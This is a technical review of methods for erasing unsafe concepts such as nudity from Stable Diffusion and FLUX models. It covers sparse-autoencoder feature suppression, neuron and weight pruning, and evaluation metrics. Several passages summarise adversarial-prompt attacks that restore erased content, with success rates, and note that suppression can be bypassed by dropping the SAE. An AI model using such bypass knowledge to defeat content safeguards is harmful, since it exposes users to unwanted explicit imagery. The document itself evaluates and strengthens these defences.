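# Removing unsafe visual features from diffusion models with sparse autoencoders: localisation and collateral suppression

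## How diffusion models represent images, and how removal is measured

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the description. The open Stable Diffusion models were trained on an enormous collection of captioned web images that included pornography, violence and copyrighted art. The models can therefore produce all of these, sometimes when the user has not asked for them.

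Concept erasure, or unlearning, aims to stop a trained model from generating a chosen concept while preserving its other abilities. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) consider the obvious alternative, retraining on cleaner data, too costly at the size of current datasets. *MACE* (2024) suggests that retraining may not help much either. It reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained from scratch on data filtered to exclude explicit images, shows only a minor improvement over version 1.4.

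One family of erasure methods locates the parts of the network that carry the unwanted concept and disables them. These methods have two problems. First, researchers usually find the parts by comparing prompts that name the unsafe content with prompts that do not, which may miss parts that produce the same content when the prompt does not name it. Second, the parts may also contribute to harmless content. A direction inside the network that contributes to nudity, for example, may also contribute to skin, posture or swimwear, in which case disabling it damages harmless images. This report calls that damage collateral suppression.

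### From prompt to image

Generation begins with the text encoder, a network that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

The second component, the denoising network, operates on a compressed grid of numbers called a latent, which measures 64 × 64 for a 512 × 512 picture. A separate decoder expands the finished latent into pixels. The first latent is pure Gaussian noise. At each timestep, the network receives the current latent, the timestep number and the token vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. A sampler then subtracts part of that prediction and passes the result to the next timestep. Fifty steps is a common setting. The model usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and amplifies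 the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

Text enters the picture through cross-attention. Each position in the grid produces a query vector and each token produces a key and a value. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the position receives the weighted average of the token values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

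where $d_k$ is the length of a key. This is how the word "horse" comes to affect the region where a horse is taking shape more than the sky above it.

A cross-attention block outputs a map of activation vectors with height $h$, width $w$ and depth $d$. In the blocks that Cywiński and Deja study, the map is 16 × 16 × 1,280, so it has 256 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image, about 32 × 32 pixels in a 512-pixel picture, and a run of 50 steps yields 12,800 vectors from a single block. Because of this correspondence, a researcher can colour in the positions where an internal signal is strong and see which part of the picture it belongs to. The boundaries are approximate, however, because information about an object spreads into neighbouring patches, as Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders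 for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the denoising network is a U-Net. It shrinks the grid through several stages, enlarges it again, and passes copies of the earlier maps to the later stages. Different cross-attention blocks in a U-Net influence different aspects of the picture, which is why Cywiński and Deja use one block for objects and another for styles. Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead use a diffusion transformer, a long stack of similar blocks at one resolution, in which text tokens and image patches go through attention together. These models have no separate cross-attention layer, so a method built for the U-Net must be applied somewhere else. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, look for a suitable block by replacing blocks with an identity function, one at a time, and checking how much the target content degrades.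 On FLUX.1-dev they choose transformer block 35.

### Why one neuron serves several concepts

Often no single neuron corresponds to a concept, so the concept can't be removed by simply switching one neuron off. Cassano and colleagues describe the obstacle as polysemanticity, meaning that a single neuron can take part in several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a layer with 1,280 neurons has to represent far more than 1,280 things, so the network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons that other concepts also use. No more than 1,280 directions can all be at right angles to one another in a space of 1,280 dimensions, so some must overlap. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, call this non-orthogonal superposition and attribute much of the collateral damage from erasure to it.

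A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the separate directions. Researchers had already used SAEs for this purpose in language models when Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, in *One-Step is Enough*, carried them over to Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX. The encoder maps an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to a longer list of strengths $\mathbf{z}$, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

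$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. An SAE feature is one such entry, with its direction and its activation strength. Cywiński and Deja enforce sparsity with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero:

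$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})\right)$$

During training they apply the limit to a whole batch of vectors at once, so that a detailed patch can use more features than an empty one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, with a small weight $\alpha$, puts dead features back to work, meaning features that have not been active for a long stretch of training (10 million samples in their case).

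A toy case shows what the decomposition buys. Suppose activation vectors had three numbers and the dictionary contained a direction for bare skin, $\mathbf{d}_1=(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and one for a beach, $\mathbf{d}_2=(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Leaving out the offsets, the vector for a patch with both is

$$(3, 10, 8) = 5\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 10\,\mathbf{d}_2$$

The second neuron has the value 10, of which 4 comes from skin and 6 from the beach. Setting that neuron to zero leaves $(3, 0, 8)$, which damages the beach's contribution and keeps some of the skin's. Setting the skin feature to zero leaves $(0, 6, 8)$, which is exactly the beach's contribution. If a third dictionary entry had a strength of 0.7, TopK with $k=2$ would drop it. If the true vector were $(3, 11, 8)$ and the encoder returned the same two strengths, the reconstruction would be off by $(0, 1, 0)$, a squared error of 1.

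The example works only because the encoder found the right strengths. The two directions overlap, so projecting the vector onto the skin direction would have given 9.8 instead of 5. Real SAEs are less exact than this example. Cywiński and Deja trained two, each with $k=32$ and 20,480 features, sixteen times the length of the activation vector. These leave 18 and 20 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Jiang and colleagues use the same $k$ with only 1,280 features, no more than the number of neurons in the layer.

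Training an SAE of this kind requires no labels, so nobody knows in advance which feature represents which concept. Localisation is the task of finding this out. Researchers usually do it by comparing the activations from a contrast set, which consists of one group of prompts with the concept and one without.

### Kinds of prompt and kinds of intervention

An explicit prompt names the unsafe content, for instance with the word "nude". Contrast sets consist largely of such prompts. In a typical example, Jiang and colleagues use pairs of nearly identical descriptions, only one of which mentions nudity.

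An implicit prompt doesn't name the unsafe content but still tends to produce it, perhaps because it names an artist or setting associated with nudity in the training images. Attackers optimise adversarial prompts to make a protected model produce what its developers removed. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that bring the content back. Some attacks, including the common Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, work without access to the protected model's internals, while UnlearnDiffAtk needs it.

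Good results on ordinary prompts are weak evidence that a model will resist attacks. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a model edited with MACE produced nudity for 8.5 percent of the UnlearnDiffAtk test prompts before the attack and 73.7 percent after it. For UCE, an older method that rewrites cross-attention weights with a closed-form formula, the figures were 25.4 and 86.4 percent.

Once a method has localised a concept, it can remove it by pruning or by feature suppression. Pruning, which *ConceptPrune* (2024) uses, permanently sets neurons or weights to zero, and the pruned model then runs like any other. Feature suppression leaves the weights unchanged and inserts the SAE into the running network. At every timestep, it encodes the activation vectors, lowers or reverses the strengths of the chosen features, decodes the result and passes it on. The operator can change the features or the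 strength of the suppression for each picture, but generation is slower (by about 10 percent in Cywiński and Deja's system). Jiang and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights of an open model can bypass the suppression by running the model without the SAE.

### Counting nudity

The standard test set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which contains 4,703 prompts on themes that include sexual content and violence. Jiang and colleagues describe all of them as implicit. *VCE* (2025), a paper on a different class of image generator, makes the more careful claim that the set contains a considerable number of implicit sexual prompts. Most of the prompts have little to do with nudity. *ConceptPrune* reports that the unmodified Stable Diffusion model produces nudity for 796 of them, or 17 percent. A score over the whole set therefore depends on a minority of its prompts, and it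 does not separate success on implicit prompts from success on the rest.

NudeNet, the detector usually used to measure removal, marks exposed body parts in an image and gives each mark a confidence score. The NudeNet count is the total number of marks above a chosen confidence threshold across all images, so one image can add several to the count. *ConceptPrune* counts images instead, so its reported fall from 796 to 47 can't be compared directly with counts of body parts.

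The list of body parts matters as much as the unit. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine classes, including feet, armpits and bellies. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) leaves those three out. They make up about half of the unmodified model's count in the papers that include them. Cassano and colleagues concede that bellies and armpits often appear in pictures without nudity, so a picture of a swimmer or a dancer can raise the score. A method may therefore bring the total close to zero partly by removing harmless content.

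NudeNet also flags nothing in a picture with nobody in it, or in a grey rectangle, so both count as successful removals. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a low flag rate does not show that the scene is still relevant to the prompt. For violence, researchers use another classifier, Q16, which judges whether a whole image is inappropriate and also does not check its relevance to the prompt.

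### Measuring what survives

UnlearnCanvas tests removal on harmless concepts, using 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. It provides a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these objects and styles, and classifiers that recognise them. Prompts take the form "An image of {object} in {style} style". If the task is to remove horses, unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of pictures generated from horse prompts that the classifier does not label as horses. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of pictures of the other objects that it still labels correctly, and cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share whose style it still recognises.

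The classifier has to assign one of its labels to every image, even a smeared or empty one. Such an image counts as a successful removal as long as the label is not "horse". Cassano and colleagues object that the three scores ignore visual quality, so they add an artefact rate. The forced choice can also lower a method's score unfairly. When Cywiński and Deja attacked their own system with adversarial prompts, UA for objects dropped sharply, even though the objects had mostly not come back. Nothing had replaced them, so the classifier's labels were close to random and sometimes matched the removed object. The CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name barely changed, rising from 0.233 to 0.240.

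The benchmark's shared model and classifiers keep results fairly stable between papers. Cywiński and Deja report an average of 83.7 percent for their system on objects, and Cassano and colleagues report 82.3 percent for the same system. But UnlearnCanvas contains no unsafe content, so a good score for removing horses is indirect evidence of how well a method removes nudity, where the related harmless content (skin, bodies, classical sculpture) is much more similar to the target.

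For general image quality, most papers generate pictures from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts each picture into a vector, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in two sets of pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

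A lower FID is better. Because FID describes whole sets of images, it can hide the complete loss of something that few captions mention, and everyday captions seldom mention the things that nudity removal is most likely to damage. FID can even improve after an edit. In the table of Cassano and colleagues, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 14.04 and the model edited with *MACE* scores 13.42. The *MACE* paper notes that this kind of fine-tuning has no consistent effect on FID in either direction.

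The meaning of an FID score depends on which images the generated ones are compared with. Shi and colleagues use FID to measure the shift away from the original model's own pictures, so their score of 1.15 means that the output has hardly changed. It does not show that their pictures are better than those of a model that scores 14.04 against real photographs. FID also comes out higher on small sets. ESD, a widely used fine-tuning method, scores between 14 and 17 in the tables of Cassano and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues, but 47.46 in the table of Jiang and colleagues, who generated pictures from only 1,000 captions.

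The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the text and the image, usually multiplied by 100. A model that ignores its prompts would score low, but the score is poor at detecting small losses, since an image can lack a detail or contain a distorted hand and still match the prompt overall. Scores also depend on the set-up. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.34 in two of these papers and 26.63 in *PEAK*.

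### One model, three baselines

The NudeNet count has the worst problem of this kind. Three papers report it for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, using the same eight body-part categories.

| Body part | Cassano and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 266 | 183 | 264 |
| Belly | 170 | 171 | 132 |
| Armpits | 148 | 129 | 115 |
| Feet | 63 | 42 | 17 |
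| Male breasts | 42 | 46 | 19 |
| Buttocks | 29 | 44 | 21 |
| Female genitalia | 18 | 21 | 9 |
| Male genitalia | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 743 | 646 | 582 |

Jiang and colleagues generated one image per prompt and set the confidence threshold at 0.6. The other two papers state no threshold. Different thresholds could explain only part of the disagreement between the counts. Lowering the threshold on a fixed set of images cannot reduce the number of detections in any category, yet Shi and colleagues report more than twice as many buttocks and feet as Jiang and colleagues and far fewer female breasts. The images or the version of the detector must therefore have differed as well.

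Counts for the same method also vary between other papers. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* uses a stricter threshold of 0.75 and finds 74 exposed parts for *MACE*, excluding feet, armpits and bellies. In the same categories, Cassano and colleagues report 34, and Jiang and colleagues, at the looser threshold of 0.6, report 39. Even papers that use the same threshold can rank the methods differently. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) also uses 0.6 and reports 123 detections for *MACE* and 55 for ESD-u, a variant of ESD, whereas Cassano and colleagues report 111 for *MACE* and 123 for ESD-u.

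Some papers show how much NudeNet settings vary. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses version 2 for one attack benchmark and version 3.4 for others, with a threshold of 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev, all to match earlier work. It keeps the settings constant within each table and claims only that results in the same table are comparable. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses a threshold of 0.8 because NudeNet produces so many false positives at lower values.

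Even a single table may mix results from different sources. For Safe Latent Diffusion, an early method that steers generation away from unsafe content, Shi and colleagues report the same eight numbers in the same order as Cassano and colleagues, but under different headings. One paper lists 72 detections as bellies and the other lists them as female genitalia, which makes the method appear to have more than tripled detections in that category. Shi and colleagues most likely copied the row from earlier work and mislabelled the columns. If so, the improvement they calculate for the method, from 646 to 212, compares counts made under different conditions.

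The headline results of *OrthoEraser* and *PEAK*, 5 and 6 remaining detections respectively, therefore cannot be used to rank the two methods. Each result can be compared only with its own baseline (646 for *OrthoEraser*, 582 for *PEAK*) and with competing methods tested in the same paper on the same prompts with the same detector settings.

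## ConceptPrune and component attribution: finding and pruning neurons without a sparse autoencoder

Before Cywiński and Deja used SAEs to remove concepts, several researchers had looked for concepts directly in the diffusion model's neurons and weights. *ConceptPrune* (2024) compares how strongly neurons respond to prompts with and without the concept. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate how much each weight contributes to the concept. Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, train a mask that determines which weights to keep.

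Pruning is permanent and quick. Nguyen and colleagues needed about five minutes to remove nudity with ConceptPrune and one minute with their own method, compared with more than an hour and a half for ESD. But pruning is safe only if the pruned weights do little besides produce the unwanted concept.

### Selecting weights by their response

Most earlier editing methods worked on the attention layers. *ConceptPrune* instead examines the feed-forward networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which process the vector at each image position separately. The U-Net has 16 of them, each with two linear layers:

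$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_1\mathbf{z}), \qquad \mathbf{z}' = W_2\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the input vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations of the hidden neurons. The entry $W_2[i,j]$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$. ConceptPrune removes only entries of $W_2$.

The contrast set for nudity consists of pairs such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman", with the last word taken from a list of words for people. Every prompt with the concept is therefore explicit. For objects, the pairs have the form "a parachute in a garden" and "a garden". The model runs on both groups from the same starting noise, and each weight receives a score at each timestep:

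$$S[i,j] = \left|W_2[i,j]\right| \cdot \lVert \mathbf{h}_j \rVert_2$$

The norm covers the activations of neuron $j$ across all prompts in the group and all image positions. The score comes from Wanda, which shrinks language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores, because the models can do without them. ConceptPrune instead deletes weights with high scores.

A weight qualifies if its score on the concept prompts is in the top $k$ percent of its row and higher than its score on the reference prompts. The paper calls such a weight a "skilled neuron", although it is a single connection between neurons. The method repeats the test over the early timesteps, when the model appears to determine the image's objects and style, and prunes every weight that qualifies at any of them. For nudity, $k$ is 1 and the timestep setting is 9. Across the concepts in the paper, the pruned weights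 make up less than 3 percent of the matrices examined and about 0.12 percent of the whole model.

Both scores in the second condition contain the same factor $|W_2[i,j]|$, so the condition only tests whether neuron $j$ is more active with the concept than without it, even slightly. A neuron with a norm of 10.1 on the "naked" prompts and 10.0 on the others would pass, and its largest weights would then be candidates for pruning. The score measures a correlation between a neuron's activity and a word in the prompt. It also ignores the sign of the weight, so it can't distinguish a weight that pushes the output towards nudity from one that pushes it away.

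Even so, the selection does find weights related to the target concept. *ConceptPrune* reports 94.1 percent fewer images with nudity on I2P, compared with 88 percent for ESD and 85.6 percent for UCE. It also reports a reverse experiment, which pruned weights that scored higher on the reference prompts than on prompts with Van Gogh's style. The depicted object disappeared and the style remained, but the only evidence for this is sample images, without measurements.

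To measure the effect on retained content, ConceptPrune reports general quality scores after removing styles and objects, but not after removing nudity. Removing an artist's style raised FID on everyday captions from 14.5 to 16.9 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 29.9. The object tests used ten ImageNet classes and a standard image classifier. After pruning, the classifier recognised the removed object in an average of 1.8 percent of its images and the other objects in 80.4 percent of theirs. However, the paper also reports that removing the English springer removed some related dog breeds. In another experiment, pruning the weights for male or female figures sometimes removed the person altogether.

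### From response to contribution

Nguyen and colleagues define $J(c,w)$ as a measure of how well a model with weights $w$ generates concept $c$, and they estimate how $J$ would change if a given weight were zero. This is a direct estimate of a causal effect, which a neuron's response to a concept does not measure.

One way to find out is to zero many random groups of weights, record $J$ each time and fit a linear model to the results. The coefficient of each weight is then its contribution. Earlier researchers created 100,000 such data points to explain a single prediction of an image classifier, which would take far too long with a diffusion model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a first-order Taylor approximation:

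$$J(c,w) - J(c,w \text{ with } w_i = 0) \approx w_i\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Backpropagation computes the derivative for every weight at once, so one forward and one backward pass can score the entire model. Components with positive scores promote the concept, so removing them should lower $J$, while those with negative scores inhibit it, so removing them should raise $J$.

To remove a concept, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the model's noise predictions for the concept prompt and for an empty prompt. If the difference were zero, the concept prompt would have no effect on the image. This method needs no matched pairs of prompts, but for nudity it still uses an explicit prompt, the single word "naked".

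A small example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose that three hidden neurons feed one output through weights A, B and C, that the rest of the network adds 8 to this output, and that the prediction for the empty prompt is 0. With the concept prompt, the output is

$$8 + (1.5 \times 2) + (-0.5 \times 4) + (1 \times 1) = 10$$

so $J = 10^2 = 100$. The derivative of $J$ with respect to a weight is $2 \times 10$ times the activation of its neuron. Multiplying by the weight gives the attribution.

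| Weight | Activation with concept | Activation without | ConceptPrune score | Attribution | Actual fall in $J$ if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 60 | 51 |
| B = −0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −40 | −44 |
| C = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 19 |

All three neurons are more active with the concept than without it. If we can prune two weights, ConceptPrune's score selects A and B, although B inhibits the concept. Pruning them reduces the output only to 9 and $J$ to 81. Attribution selects A and C, and pruning those reduces the output to 6 and $J$ to 36.

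The attributions are estimates, and here the error equals the square of the weight's contribution to the output: 1 for C, 4 for B and 9 for A. The estimates are therefore least accurate for the largest contributions, which are the ones the method selects. Nguyen and colleagues tested their estimates by removing small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted and actual changes correlated well. Predicting the effect of removing all the highest-scoring weights together is harder.

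Both scores also miss the effect of pruning on prompts that are not included in their calculations. Suppose the neuron behind C responds to warm colours and has an activation of 5 when the prompt asks for a sunset. Pruning C takes 5 off the output for that prompt as well, but neither score reflects this because neither calculation includes a sunset.

### Removing promoters and inhibitors

Nguyen and colleagues pruned the top 0.075 percent of positive components for "naked" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The number of NudeNet detections on I2P fell from 798 to 43, while the CLIP score on everyday captions hardly changed (31.32 before, 31.30 after). Detections of female breasts fell from 271 to 6, but those of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 13.

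The method worked less well on some other models. The count fell from 748 to 95 on Stable Diffusion XL, from 514 to 157 on version 3.5 and from 761 to 277 on version 2.1. RECE, a competing method that edits the cross-attention weights, left only 18 detections on version 2.1 but somewhat reduced image quality.

The search for inhibitors used a different objective, based on how accurately the model denoises images of the concept, so the two kinds of component are not opposite ends of one ranking. Removing the inhibitors of an object made the model better at drawing it. The share of cassette-player images that a classifier recognised rose from 7.2 to 27.6 percent, and for chain saws it rose from 69 to 98.2 percent. Removing the inhibitors of nudity raised the NudeNet count from 798 to 991. On version 2.1, the count rose only from 761 to 786, so the inhibitors of nudity matter much less in that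 model.

Another experiment casts doubt on the assumption that contributions add linearly. Nguyen and colleagues strengthened an object's inhibitors instead of removing its promoters. Multiplying the inhibitors by 1.5 left the average recognition rate for the target objects at about 78 percent, the same as in the unmodified model, while multiplying them by 2 cut it to 3.5 percent. Under the linear assumption, the smaller change would have had half the effect of the larger one on $J$. Recognition rates need not change linearly with $J$, since a classifier can keep recognising an object until its last distinctive details disappear. But the drop is large enough that we shouldn't read an attribution score as a weight's fixed share of a concept.

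### Why concept neurons respond again

Yang and colleagues start from a different problem: models fine-tuned to forget a concept often produce it again under adversarial prompts. To find out why, they compared the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a version edited by ESD. Their contrast is thus between two models given the same prompts. For each neuron, here a whole channel of the U-Net's convolutional blocks, they measured how far ESD had reduced its activation:

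$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z^{*}(c)\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{z}(c)\rVert_1\right]$$

where $z^{*}$ is the neuron's activation map in the original model, $\tilde{z}$ is its map in the edited one and $c$ is a prompt with the concept. They labelled the five neurons with the largest drop in each layer as concept neurons. They then measured how much each neuron in the edited model changed when an adversarial prompt $c_{\mathrm{adv}}$ replaced the ordinary one:

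$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{z}(c) - \tilde{z}(c_{\mathrm{adv}})\rVert_1\right]$$

Concept neurons changed more than other neurons for all three concepts tested (nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches). In the sample images, they are active in the original model, inactive after ESD and active again under attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning only stops ordinary prompts from activating these neurons. The neurons and their outgoing connections still work, so a different prompt can activate them again, whereas a weight fixed at zero transmits nothing for any prompt.

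The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. Neither score adjusts for how active a neuron usually is, so a neuron with generally large activations would tend to score highly on both, even if it had no special connection with nudity.

Yang and colleagues decided against deleting the concept neurons because their score does not show that a neuron serves only one concept. Citing earlier research on individual units in image networks, they warn that some neurons control general properties such as colour or material. For example, a neuron that helps produce the colour of skin might also help produce sand or wood. Deleting it would cut all its connections, including those that matter only for the harmless uses.

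### Learning which weights to remove

Yang and colleagues therefore prune individual weights and let training choose them. They multiply each original weight by a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$M(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10m}}$$

The weights stay fixed, and only $m$ changes. It starts at 1 for every weight, so the mask is almost exactly 1 and the model is practically unaltered. Training then adjusts $m$ to minimise an existing erasure loss. In the version called P-ESD, this is ESD's loss, which moves the model's prediction for the concept prompt away from the concept. After 250 steps, the method sets every weight with a mask value of 0.5 or less ($m \le 0$) to zero and restores the others to full strength.

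Unlike attribution, this method trains the mask values together, so it accounts for how weights interact. P-ESD prunes about 0.0012 percent of the weights, roughly a hundredth of ConceptPrune's share. Its loss has no term for harmless content, so any protection for that content comes from the small size of the edit.

On I2P, P-ESD reduced the NudeNet count from 817 to 19, compared with 122 for ESD. The improvement over ESD was larger under attack. P-ESD prevented nudity for 86 percent of a set of sexual prompts under UnlearnDiffAtk and 82 percent under another attack, P4D, compared with 40 and 39 percent for ESD.

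Yang and colleagues also tested deleting neurons, by switching off the highest-scoring concept neuron in each layer of the ESD-edited model. This improved concept removal, but FID rose from 14.32 to 17.31, whereas P-ESD scored 13.60. The result supports their warning about neurons with several functions only indirectly, because FID doesn't separately measure damage to colours or materials. The comparison also changes two things at once, since P-ESD's mask removes weights instead of neurons and selects them by training instead of by activation. Deleting neurons chosen in a better way might have done less damage.

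### Does pruning remove only the concept?

Later tests of ConceptPrune found more damage to harmless objects than the original paper did. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the same ten ImageNet classes. On average, the recognition rate for the other objects fell from 78 to 66 percent, and the removed object was still recognisable in 13 percent of its images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5 and had to choose a value for a setting the ConceptPrune paper does not describe, so some of the gap may come from the set-up. But Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, found similar damage on version 1.5. For four removed objects, they report retention scores between 65 and 73 percent for the other classes. Removing garbage trucks raised FID on everyday captions from 17.00 to 28.33.

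FID rose much less when ConceptPrune removed nudity. Sun and colleagues found that it reached only 17.50, while the NudeNet count fell from 665 to 33. One possible reason is that ConceptPrune uses a threshold of 1 percent for nudity and 2 percent for objects. Another is that FID on everyday captions is a poor measure of the damage caused by removing nudity.

A better estimate of contribution reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. With attribution, the other objects in the test by Nguyen and colleagues fell from 78 to 71 percent. Some loss was avoidable, since UCE kept them at 79 percent in the same table. The damage also depended heavily on where they pruned:

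| Pruned part of the U-Net | Removed object still recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesised that a small number of components represents each concept and that removing them leaves other concepts unaffected. They regard the hypothesis as confirmed, but their results support only the first part well. They acknowledge that some of the removed components probably serve several concepts, and that removing Rembrandt's style can affect Caravaggio's. A positive attribution for nudity is evidence that a weight helps to produce nudity, but finding out whether it does only that would also require measuring its contribution to harmless concepts.

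Pruning also does not reliably remove the whole concept. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack brought nudity back in 64.8 percent of attempts in ConceptPrune's own test and 78 percent in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues' own attribution method did only somewhat better, at 68 percent. Sun and colleagues report 1 percent for ConceptPrune, but their attack was probably weaker, since it succeeded against ESD in 27 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent in the other two papers. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) partly restored concepts removed by this kind of pruning, using no data or retraining. The average recognition rate for erased objects rose from 8 to 54 percent.

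Research on memorised training images suggests that content survives partly because the weights selected for pruning depend on the input. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method by ConceptPrune's first author that uses the same Wanda score to stop a model from copying particular images. They gave the model different inputs that all reproduced the same image and checked which weights the method selected for each. In most layers, the overlap between two selections was below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as low as between selections for different images. Pruning 1 percent of the weights stopped the original captions from reproducing any of the images, but other inputs still reproduced 72 percent of them. Pruning 10 percent removed the images but substantially damaged the model's other output.

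Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing one image is a different task from removing a broad concept, so these figures don't carry over directly to nudity, though the mechanism could still matter there. Some of the weights selected with the word "naked" may connect that word to nude images, while other weights may produce similar images from prompts without it. The large reductions on I2P suggest that the selected weights also affect many prompts that don't name nudity, but we can't tell how many from a total for the whole benchmark.

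## SAeUron: suppressing sparse features inside the image network

Cywiński and Deja designed SAeUron to be more selective than weight pruning, which affects every image the model generates. SAeUron inserts an SAE after one of the U-Net's cross-attention blocks and reverses the activations of the few features that respond most specifically to the unwanted concept, at the image positions where those features are active.

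### Training on every denoising step

Activation vectors represent little more than noise at the first denoising step and a nearly finished picture at the last. Some earlier researchers trained a separate SAE for each timestep, and Surkov and colleagues used a model that generates a picture in a single step. Cywiński and Deja instead trained one SAE on vectors from all 50 steps, treating each position in each activation map as a separate example. Its features tended to be active mostly in either the early steps or the middle and later ones.

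To choose the blocks, SAeUron replaced each cross-attention block in turn with an identity function and compared the resulting images. Replacing up.1.2 made the style almost vanish, so SAeUron used this block to remove styles. Replacing up.1.1 degraded objects more than replacing any other block did, so SAeUron used it to remove objects. But the objects were still visible, so other blocks must contribute to them too, and an SAE trained on up.1.1 doesn't represent those contributions.

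For UnlearnCanvas, the training pictures came from 80 simple prompts for each of the 20 objects, combined with the benchmark's styles. The pictures included every concept that SAeUron later removed. Training took about 28 hours for the object SAE and 59 hours for the style SAE on one graphics card.

In a separate experiment, Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles. Removal succeeded in 99.8 percent of cases for those styles and in 51 percent for the other 25. Removing a style the SAE had not been trained on also did more damage to the remaining styles, which the classifier recognised in only 67 percent of their pictures. They present the 51 percent as evidence that SAEs generalise, which is fair, but a safety filter that fails about half the time on unfamiliar content would need training data that covers whatever it is meant to block.

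### Scoring the features

To find the features for a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja collect activations $D_c$ from prompts with the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ from prompts without it. They compute the average activation $\mu$ of each feature $i$ at each timestep $t$, and then its score:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_{j}\mu(j,t,D_c)+\delta}-\frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_{j}\mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})+\delta}$$

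The constant $\delta$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation of all features, so the score is the difference between its share with the concept and its share without it.

Suppose the target is cats, and the average activations of all features add up to 40 on cat prompts and 50 on the others. Three features might then score as follows:

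| Feature | Average on cat prompts | Share of 40 | Average on other prompts | Share of 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| B | 6 | 0.15 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| C | 4 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.096 |

Feature B is the most active of the three on cat prompts, so a ranking by activation alone would select it. But B is about as active on other prompts, perhaps because it responds to fur, grass and other fine textures. The subtraction is meant to exclude such features, and it gives B a low score, so SAeUron would not suppress it.

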